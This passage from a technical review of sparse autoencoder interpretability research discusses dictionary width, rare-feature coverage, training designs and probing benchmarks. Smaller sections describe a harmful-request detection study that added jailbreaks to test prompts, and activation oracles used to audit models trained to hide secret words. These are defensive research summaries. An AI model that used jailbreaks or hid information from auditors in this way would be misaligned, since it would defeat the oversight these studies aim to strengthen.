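More recent tests of this kind show little benefit from larger dictionaries. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, trained dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Across this 32-fold increase, the average accuracy of the best single latent on 113 tasks rose from 76.7% to 77.3% for BatchTopK and from 76.8% to 77.4% for Matryoshka. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, the match between single latents and labelled bird traits in one image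 model peaked at 512 latents for BatchTopK, then declined as the dictionary grew.

The extra latents may still be useful despite these results. If the 113 tasks concern fairly common concepts, the narrowest dictionary may already have latents for them, and adding thousands of latents for rare concepts would not change the scores. The survey of names in Claude 3 Sonnet is better evidence about width because it included rare concepts and found more of them in wider dictionaries.

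### Rare features in a wide dictionary

Vafaii and colleagues also ran a test that was not in the original SynthSAEBench study. They gave dictionaries 16,384 latents, one for each true feature in the benchmark, and measured the average F1 score for detecting the rarest quarter of the features. A feature that no latent detects lowers this average.

| Design | L0 | Dead latents | F1 on rarest quarter | F1 with improved training |
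|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 45 | 8,092 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 35 | 1,672 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 5,159 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| ReLU | 35 | 149 | 0.52 | – |
| Matching pursuit | 30 | 2 | 0.82 | – |
| BeFOND | 36 | under 1 | 0.95 | – |

Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explains what the previous picks left unexplained. Vafaii and colleagues developed BeFOND.

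About half of JumpReLU's latents were dead. When Vafaii and colleagues trained it with 4,096 latents on the same data, only about one was dead. Quadrupling the width therefore only doubled the number of live latents.

The improved training recipes revive dead latents, or stop them from dying, and lower the learning rate towards the end of training. They raised the scores a great deal without increasing width, so most of the original shortfall for JumpReLU and Matryoshka came from training. The recipes also changed L0. Matryoshka's L0 rose from 20 to 35, close to the data's average of 34 features per sample, which probably explains some of its gain. Vafaii and colleagues ran each improved recipe with only one random seed.

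BeFOND replaces the encoder with a procedure that estimates the probability that each latent's concept is present and repeatedly revises each estimate in light of the others. If the directions for asthma and bronchitis overlap, an activation may at first look like evidence for both. Once asthma accounts for most of the activation, the estimate for bronchitis falls. Vafaii and colleagues prove that an encoder generally can't calculate these probabilities exactly if it computes each latent from a single fixed measurement of the input, as most designs do.

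BeFOND also changes how quickly latents learn. Suppose a feature has frequency p, its latent currently has direction w, and the best direction is w*. Ordinary gradient descent moves the latent at the rate

dw/dt = −η · p · (w − w*)

where η is the learning rate. The latent learns only when the feature is present, so a feature that appears in 1 in 2,000 samples takes 200 times as long to learn as one that appears in 1 in 10. BeFOND divides each update by an estimate of how often the latents are active, which gives

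dw/dt = −η · (w − w*)

Common and rare features then improve at the same speed. The proof holds the inferred activations fixed during each update and assumes that the frequency estimates are accurate.

Adam, the optimizer that most sparse autoencoders use, already corrects part of this imbalance. In Vafaii and colleagues' simplified analysis, if N features follow a power law with exponent s, the slowest feature takes at least N^s times as long to learn as the fastest with ordinary gradient descent, and at least N^(s/2) times as long with Adam. For 16,384 features and s = 1, these lower bounds are 16,384 and 128.

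In an experiment that changed BeFOND's update rules, the full method detected rare features better after 1,000 updates than two versions with ordinary gradients did after 100,000. Slow learning is therefore another possible reason a dictionary lacks a rare concept, and extra latents would not fix it.

Even the rarest features in this benchmark are thousands of times more common than the names missing from the widest Claude dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, whose true features are unknown, BeFOND's accuracy with one latent rose from 77.1% to 78.9% as the dictionary widened, about three times the gain of the other designs. This suggests that BeFOND makes better use of extra latents, but it isn't evidence that BeFOND finds rare concepts in a real model. BeFOND also needs more computation because it recalculates its estimates several times for every token.

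### Nested dictionaries

Extra latents often represent finer versions of concepts that a dictionary already had. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the stitching study doubled a dictionary's width, only a third of the latents in the wider dictionary represented new concepts. If a dictionary grows from 10,000 to 20,000 latents, that third is about 6,700 latents, or two thirds of the number added. The other latents can still split or absorb general concepts, which Matryoshka training aims to prevent.

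Bussmann and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B that contained four smaller ones, made up of its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents. The loss adds up the errors of all five:

Loss = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Each reconstruction uses only the latents in its own dictionary. A latent among the first 2,048 can reduce all five errors, while one among the last 34,816 can reduce only one. The first group therefore has to reconstruct text without specialised latents. If its "dog" latent did not activate on golden retrievers, the small dictionaries would reconstruct those tokens badly.

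In the simplest allocation model, where concepts are unrelated and either present or absent, nesting does not change coverage. The most frequent concepts take the places that count five times and less frequent ones take the places that count once, but the same 65,536 concepts have a latent. Nesting can change coverage only when concepts are related. For instance, keeping a latent for "dog" could leave one fewer for a breed.

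Bussmann and colleagues tested whether general latents, such as those for the first letter of a word, missed words that had their own latents. At an L0 of 40, the rate of these misses, called the absorption rate, was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. Its reconstruction was slightly worse (70% of variance explained instead of 72%), and it took about 50% longer to train.

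The evidence on rare concepts is mixed. On a model that plays chess, where researchers can list board features and check for them, Matryoshka covered about as many as the other designs, and slightly fewer at high L0. More encouragingly, it scored better than BatchTopK on the rarest features in SynthSAEBench. Avoiding absorption may help there, because so many of the benchmark's features belong to hierarchies. But the two designs had different L0 values, and no one seems to have compared their coverage of rare names in a language model.

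A general concept can be rare. Few words start with Q, but "starts with Q" is more general than any of them. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty against splitting and absorption, compares absorption rates for the 26 letters in a BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had rates below 0.1, similar to or lower than those of common letters. Rarity alone doesn't seem to make a general concept more prone to absorption.

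### Sharing activations among latents

A TopK dictionary gives every token the same number of active latents, even though some tokens are harder to reconstruct than others. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats these activations as a budget to divide across a whole batch of tokens. He considers two alternatives to TopK:

- **Mutual Choice** works in almost the same way as BatchTopK, so a difficult token can have more active latents than an easy one.
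- **Feature Choice** gives each latent a quota of tokens. The latent fires on the tokens that match it best, up to its quota.

The quotas in Feature Choice follow Zipf's law, so a few latents fire very often and most fire rarely. Giving every latent an equal quota lowered the loss recovered by more than 10%. On GPT-2, both methods preserved the model's predictions better than TopK at the same L0.

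Ayonrinde also adds a loss term for "dying" latents, which still fire but much less often than the Zipf curve predicts. A latent that rarely fires receives few updates, which makes it less useful, so it fires even less. The term trains dying latents to reconstruct part of the remaining error before they stop firing.

Feature Choice had no dead latents because its rule requires every latent to fire in every training batch. This is a problem for very rare concepts. Ayonrinde used batches of 1,536 tokens, so a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens would be present in only about one batch in 8,000. In all the others, its latent would have to fire on something else.

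The same kind of rule can work well when features are more common. Vafaii and colleagues' improved recipe for BatchTopK reserved at least one activation per batch for each latent during most of training. The F1 score on rare features rose from 0.30 to 0.59, although other changes also contributed. Each batch had 1,024 samples, and even the rarest feature appeared in about half the batches, so the latents fairly often had relevant samples to learn from.

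Sharing activations without quotas seems to do little for rare concepts. BatchTopK did much worse than TopK in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, and its rule does not stop stronger latents from displacing weak or rarely used ones.

### Weighting errors by their effect on predictions

The usual loss penalizes two errors of the same size equally, even if only one changes what the language model predicts. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that changes of the same size could differ in their effect by as much as a factor of 1,000, depending on their direction. A dictionary could therefore omit a concept that strongly affects the output because leaving it out hardly increases the reconstruction error.

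End-to-end training replaces the reconstruction error with a measure of how much the model's predicted probabilities change when researchers insert the reconstruction. In the simple allocation model, a latent then saves

p × (average harm to predictions when the concept is missing)

instead of frequency times squared strength. A concept that appears on 1 in 100,000 tokens would deserve a latent as much as one that appears on 1 in 1,000, if omitting it did 100 times as much harm each time. This helps rare concepts that matter a great deal when they appear, such as a name that determines the next word. Between two equally important concepts, the more frequent one still comes first.

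*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that end-to-end dictionaries needed fewer active latents per token, and fewer latents overall, to preserve the same amount of the model's performance. They achieve this partly by leaving out information that the model represents but does not use for its predictions on that text, which reduces coverage for someone who wants a complete inventory of the model's concepts. End-to-end training can also exploit unnatural activations that produce the right output without resembling anything the model normally computes. Olmo and colleagues mention this as a possible reason the resulting latents seem to influence the model less than ordinary ones.

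Their own method, the gradient SAE, keeps the ordinary reconstruction loss and changes only which latents are active. It ranks latents by

fᵢ · (1 + β · |aᵢ · g|)

and keeps the top k. Here fᵢ is the latent's activation before selection, aᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient, which shows how the model's prediction loss would respond to small changes in the activation vector. The number β sets how much this influence counts. A weakly active latent can then beat a stronger one if it affects the output more. Only selected latents receive updates, so training gradually favours influential directions.

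On GPT-2, gradient SAEs preserved the model's predictions slightly better than TopK at the same L0, with similar reconstruction error. At k = 32, 34% of the gradient SAEs' latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end training. These figures are weak evidence about rare concepts, because Olmo and colleagues counted a latent as dead after five batches without firing. A good latent for a rare concept would usually be counted as dead.

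Unlike both of these methods, the tilted loss gives extra weight to badly reconstructed tokens whether or not the errors affect the output. Comparing the three on a list of rare concepts would show which kind of weighting matters more.

### Dividing the dictionary into experts

Wide dictionaries would need less compute if the encoder compared each token with only some of the latents. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) divide the latents among several smaller autoencoders, called experts. A small network called a router sends each token to only one expert. An extra loss term penalizes the router for distributing tokens unevenly among the experts.

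For GPT-2, splitting the dictionary into experts and running only one per token often achieved the same error as TopK with about a tenth of the training compute. With 128 experts, a billion-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-2B would need about 18 billion multiplications per token in its encoder instead of 2.3 trillion, but it would have just as many weights to store and train.

At the same width, the dictionary divided among experts did worse than TopK. Many concepts appear in text sent to different experts, and each of those experts needs its own latent for the concept. Mudide and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of latents had a near-duplicate (a cosine above 0.9), while ordinary TopK dictionaries had none. The gap in error narrowed as the dictionaries grew.

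General concepts probably account for most of the copies. An expert for medical text and an expert for legal text both need latents for punctuation, but only the medical expert needs one for asthma. Experts could therefore help rare concepts in the same way as domain-specific training, but only if the router divides text by subject. Measurements of error and duplication can't show whether rare concepts benefit.

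Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, try to reduce the copying. Their Scale SAE sends each token to several experts and keeps the k largest activations across all of them, so different experts can handle different parts of the same token. It also exaggerates the differences between the latents within each expert. They report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than existing expert-based dictionaries.

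They also compared Scale SAE with TopK on general web text and biomedical exam questions. To match computation, they gave TopK only 768 latents and Scale SAE 24,576. Scale SAE had much lower error on web text and lower error in nearly all the biomedical tests, but the two were about equal on loss recovered for the biomedical questions. Loss recovered is an insensitive measure, but a dictionary with 32 times as many latents might have been expected to do clearly better if it had covered many more of the concepts that matter in specialised text.

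### Combining dictionaries from several seeds

Training with a different random seed can produce latents that another run missed, so researchers could pool several dictionaries to cover more concepts. The pool would gain fewer concepts than latents, though, because many latents that differ between seeds probably describe the same part of the activation space in different ways.

The simplest way to combine dictionaries is to average their reconstructions, which cancels some of their random errors but works badly for rare concepts. If only one of nine dictionaries has a latent for a concept, the average reproduces a ninth of the concept's strength and leaves 79% of its squared error. Researchers can avoid this dilution by training each new dictionary on the error left by the previous ones, as in the add-on recipe for specialised text.

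Better training may also find some of the missing concepts in a single run. Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with a ReLU dictionary on an image model, using 12,288 latents in each. About 9,000 of ConSDL's latents reappeared across seeds, while about 4,000 of the ReLU dictionary's did. On Pythia-160M, the ReLU dictionary had one latent for baseball, and ConSDL had several related ones for team names, pitching and fielding positions. These latents are repeatable, but some may be finer divisions of a concept that the ReLU dictionary already covered.

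Pooling dictionaries trained with different seeds also increases the latent budget. Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M have 32,768 latents each, or about 295,000 in total, so a fair comparison is with a single dictionary of that width trained with the same total compute. If the pool covered more of a list of rare names than the single dictionary did, the differences between seeds would be adding coverage that width alone does not.

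## Tests of dictionaries on practical tasks

A simple probe trained on the raw activations usually detects a known concept better than a dictionary does. Missing latents may be part of the reason, but the main studies can't fully separate their effect from that of other dictionary faults. Missing latents are harder to notice when people use a dictionary to find concepts they hadn't thought to look for.

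### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B and about 4,000 training prompts from one dataset of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. To some harmful prompts they added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a chatbot into complying. They made others harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the prompt contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and task changes that were not in the training set.

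They expected dictionaries to have an advantage on these new prompts because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity than a probe on raw activations to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

The probe on raw activations generalized to new kinds of prompt better than the probes on latents did. The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe on raw activations scored 1.0 on prompts like those in training and about 0.999 on the new ones. Probes using about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. No single latent could separate even the training prompts well.

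Google trained the original dictionaries for this chat model on web text formatted as user messages, so they might have missed concepts specific to chat, as Kissane and colleagues had found with refusal. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the dictionaries on real chats, which closed about half of the gap to the raw probe. Training new dictionaries on chats alone worked about as well.

They also considered whether the existing latents were all in use, leaving none free for chat concepts. To test this, they reset some of the latents to random values before fine-tuning. In other runs, they added the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning text. Neither change significantly affected detection. If the main obstacle had been a lack of free latents or of relevant examples, at least one of these changes should have helped. But the results were noisy, and the usual loss does not specifically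 train freed latents to represent harmful intent.

The most informative test used a probe trained on the dictionary's whole reconstruction, so that it could draw on every latent at once. On familiar kinds of prompt, its AUC was within 0.003 of that of a probe trained on raw activations. On new prompts, its AUC was 0.048 lower with the original dictionary and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned one. This means it ranked about 5% of pairs of harmful and harmless prompts incorrectly with the original dictionary and about 4% with the fine-tuned one, compared with about 0.1% for the raw-activation probe.

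The reconstruction had therefore lost information that helps on unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning on chats recovered only about a fifth of this loss, although it closed about half of the gap for probes on latents. The two gaps are measured differently, but the difference suggests that fine-tuning mostly gathered existing information into fewer latents.

### Probing with few or unreliable labels

A single harmful-intent task could be unusually unsuitable for dictionaries. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with 113 yes-or-no tasks, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The tasks included identifying whether an athlete played basketball, whether a place was in Italy, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a headline had made the front page.

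For each task, they selected the latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128, and trained a probe on those. They compared this probe with five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, applied to the raw activations.

For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They then compared the average test score with and without dictionary probes among the options. They did this instead of counting wins because trying more methods makes it more likely that one wins by luck. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including dictionary probes lowered the average score slightly.

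Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways they thought would favour dictionaries:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Imbalance:** between 5% and 95% of the examples were "yes".
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels were flipped.
- **Changed text:** on eight tasks, the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance by being in another language.

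Dictionary probes gave no meaningful average improvement in the first three conditions, and often did worse than logistic regression in the fourth.

Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for dictionaries in recognising harmful biology requests, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues made this change on 60 of the tasks, the share won by dictionary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also let the competing probes combine information from the whole prompt, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing dictionary probes with probes that could not do this.

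Dictionary width hardly mattered across the range tested, from about 16,000 to 1 million latents, though narrower dictionaries tended to do slightly better. A higher L0 helped, as did using more latents in each probe. A shortage of latents therefore probably doesn't explain the poor results on these tasks.

As with Vafaii and colleagues' 113 tasks, the comparison provides less evidence about rare concepts, because subjects such as basketball and Italy are common in web text. Making only 5% of the examples "yes" gives the probe fewer positive examples, but it doesn't make the concept rarer in the text the dictionary learned from.

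### What went wrong

A dictionary can have a latent for a concept and still fail to detect that concept in some inputs. In one task, a latent from a dictionary of about 131,000 detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64. They checked the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French.

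In a survey of English names, this concept would count as covered. The dictionary might also have had a separate latent for the French phrase, but Kantamneni and colleagues could not have found it because they chose the probe's latents using English sentences. Searching again with French sentences would show whether the French half of the concept was missing or stored elsewhere in the dictionary.

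Each possible fault should leave a different pattern in the two kinds of probe:

| Fault | Best single latent | Probe on the whole reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| No dedicated latent, but others combine to express the concept | Poor | Good |
| No dedicated latent, and others can't express it | Poor | Poor |
| A latent covers only part of the concept | Good on some text, poor on other text | Good if other latents cover the rest |
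| The right latents exist, but the encoder activates them wrongly | Often poor | Poor |

Kantamneni and colleagues examined individual latents on changed text, so they could identify a latent that covers only part of a concept. They did not test probes on whole reconstructions, so they couldn't measure how much information the dictionaries lost. Smith and colleagues measured that loss but couldn't tell whether it came from missing directions or an inaccurate encoder.

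Choi and colleagues' method of recalculating a trained dictionary's activations more accurately could help distinguish these two causes. If it restored the lost information about harmful intent, the encoder would be the cause. If it didn't, researchers could add latents while keeping the text and L0 the same, and see whether less information was lost.

It is also possible that harmful intent is not a single concept in the model. Suppose an activation x is a sum of concept directions a₁, a₂ and so on, with strengths z₁, z₂ and so on. A linear probe with weights w then calculates

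w · x = z₁(w · a₁) + z₂(w · a₂) + …

Unlike the unrestricted probe, a probe restricted to 20 latents can't add up small contributions from hundreds of concepts, such as violence, secrecy and an insistent tone, even if the dictionary is perfect. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of explanations. The possibilities they list include this limit, missing directions, poorly learned concepts, and latents that represent misleading patterns just as well as useful ones.

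Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. Doing worse than a probe is therefore evidence that a dictionary is the wrong tool for a task, but only weak evidence that its latent budget was too small. After these results, Google DeepMind's team deprioritized research on improving sparse autoencoders but kept them as one of its tools.

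### Scores of partly random dictionaries

Researchers usually judge dictionaries with standard benchmarks, and a good score might seem to show that few important concepts are missing. Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial test found that most designs missed over 90% of the true features, checked this by training dictionaries that were not allowed to learn properly. On Gemma-2-2B, each had 73,728 latents. They used three kinds:

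- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
- **Frozen encoder:** each latent responds to a random pattern. Only its threshold and its direction in the decoder are learned.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with where they started.

The soft-frozen dictionaries performed nearly as well as ordinary ones. In one comparison, they explained 79% of the variance, while ordinary dictionaries explained 85%. Automatic explanations of their latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. They also did about as well at editing facts, such as changing the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping French as its answer for the language Parisians speak.

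Training could still change the soft-frozen dictionaries. The cosine limit of 0.8 let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A random direction in Gemma-2-2B's activation space is almost perpendicular to any given concept, but turning it that far towards the concept raises the cosine between them to about 0.6. The encoders were also free to learn. A soft-frozen dictionary's good score may therefore partly reflect what it learned.

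The fully frozen versions are a better test. They explained only about 60% of the variance, so reconstruction did distinguish them from ordinary dictionaries. Detecting concepts with the single best latent distinguished them much less. At an L0 of 225, the ordinary dictionary and the one with a frozen decoder both scored 0.70, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Guessing scores 0.50, so the dictionary with a frozen encoder, whose latents respond to random patterns, achieved three quarters of the ordinary dictionary's improvement over chance.

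Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to chance matches, as with the untrained dictionaries scored on bird photographs. The test used common categories such as professions, languages and news topics, and didn't include rare concepts. A dictionary could do well on it without a dedicated latent for any of these categories. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the benchmarks but don't conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless.

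Chanin found similar problems on artificial data. For almost every trained dictionary, probes that could use 16 latents were over 99% accurate at detecting the features the dictionary was expected to contain. Yet the average cosine similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so dictionaries of very different quality had nearly the same probe accuracy.

Another benchmark measures how well switching off latents removes a bias from a classifier, much like Muhamed and colleagues' test with professors and nurses. A perfect dictionary scored lower on this benchmark than 11 of the 35 trained ones, and Chanin advises against using it. A high score on either test is weak evidence that a dictionary has the concepts someone needs.

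### Using dictionaries for discovery

In *Position*, Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from using dictionaries for the wrong task. To detect harmful requests, a researcher can collect examples and train a probe. But a researcher who wants to find out which concepts make people click on a headline has no concept labels to train on. A dictionary provides a long list of candidate concepts, from which the researcher can pick those that predict clicks.

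Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the texts they want to study. They select the latents that best predict an outcome and use a language model's descriptions of those latents as hypotheses. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using topic models, and people rated the hypotheses as more helpful. Lindsey and colleagues found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before a model wrote the line of a poem that ended with that word.

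Both probing studies also used latents to find flaws in their datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmful and harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected the data before running the main comparison, which also helped the raw probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for ungrammatical text did not match many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models marked 25% of a sample of those labels as wrong. The researchers later used ordinary logistic regression to find the same problem, so the dictionary was convenient but not essential.

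Peng and colleagues add that discoveries are easy to check. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, researchers can label which headlines are about protests and test the idea without the latent, so an unreliable latent does little harm.

That protects against false discoveries, but it can't reveal a concept missing from the list. The search may return a plausible substitute instead. Suppose a rare drug causes patients to return to hospital, and the dictionary has a latent for kidney disease but none for the drug. If most patients who take the drug have kidney disease, the search will return kidney disease. Checking the patients' notes will confirm that kidney disease predicts readmission, so nobody will have a reason to look for the drug.

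Researchers can check for missing concepts by comparing how well the latents and the original embeddings predict the outcome. If the embeddings do much better, the latents lack some useful information. But a concept found in one text in 10,000 can change overall accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, so this check would rarely detect that a rare concept is missing.

How much a missing concept matters depends on what the dictionary is used for. In a study of 20,000 headlines, a concept that appears in only two could hardly have a statistically reliable effect, so missing it does little harm. Movva and colleagues also train on the texts they are studying, which gives the concepts in those texts a better chance of getting a latent. Missing a rare concept matters more in a safety audit, because a model that misbehaves in only one rare situation may still be dangerous. An auditor who finds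 no suspicious latent has learned little about concepts the dictionary might not contain.

### Describing activations without a dictionary

Some newer methods avoid a fixed list by having a language model describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. They inserted the activation vectors into the oracle's processing alongside a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". They trained on about a million examples, which included answering questions about hidden instructions and predicting the text before or after an activation.

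They then tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. Across four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat all such methods, including those based on sparse autoencoders.

Users can ask an oracle about any concept, however rare, but they have to think of the question or ask one broad enough to bring up the concept. Its answers can also have gaps. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes between a concept being present in an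 activation and the oracle being able to put it into words.

Natural language autoencoders describe activations without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained one language model to describe an activation in a few paragraphs and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The first model received a higher reward when the second's reconstruction was more accurate. After training, the systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The researchers contrast these systems with dictionaries, whose latents can have "unpredictable coverage gaps".

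The method helped the team investigate an unexpected problem in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a Russian speaker despite the English prompts. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

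Some pressure against rare concepts remains even without the list, because training still minimises an average error over many activations and a short description has to leave things out. Producing a description also takes a full-sized language model, whereas a dictionary computes all its latents in one quick step. The descriptions are least reliable about specific details. For instance, when a text mentioned a historical dynasty, the description might name a king who didn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the general theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
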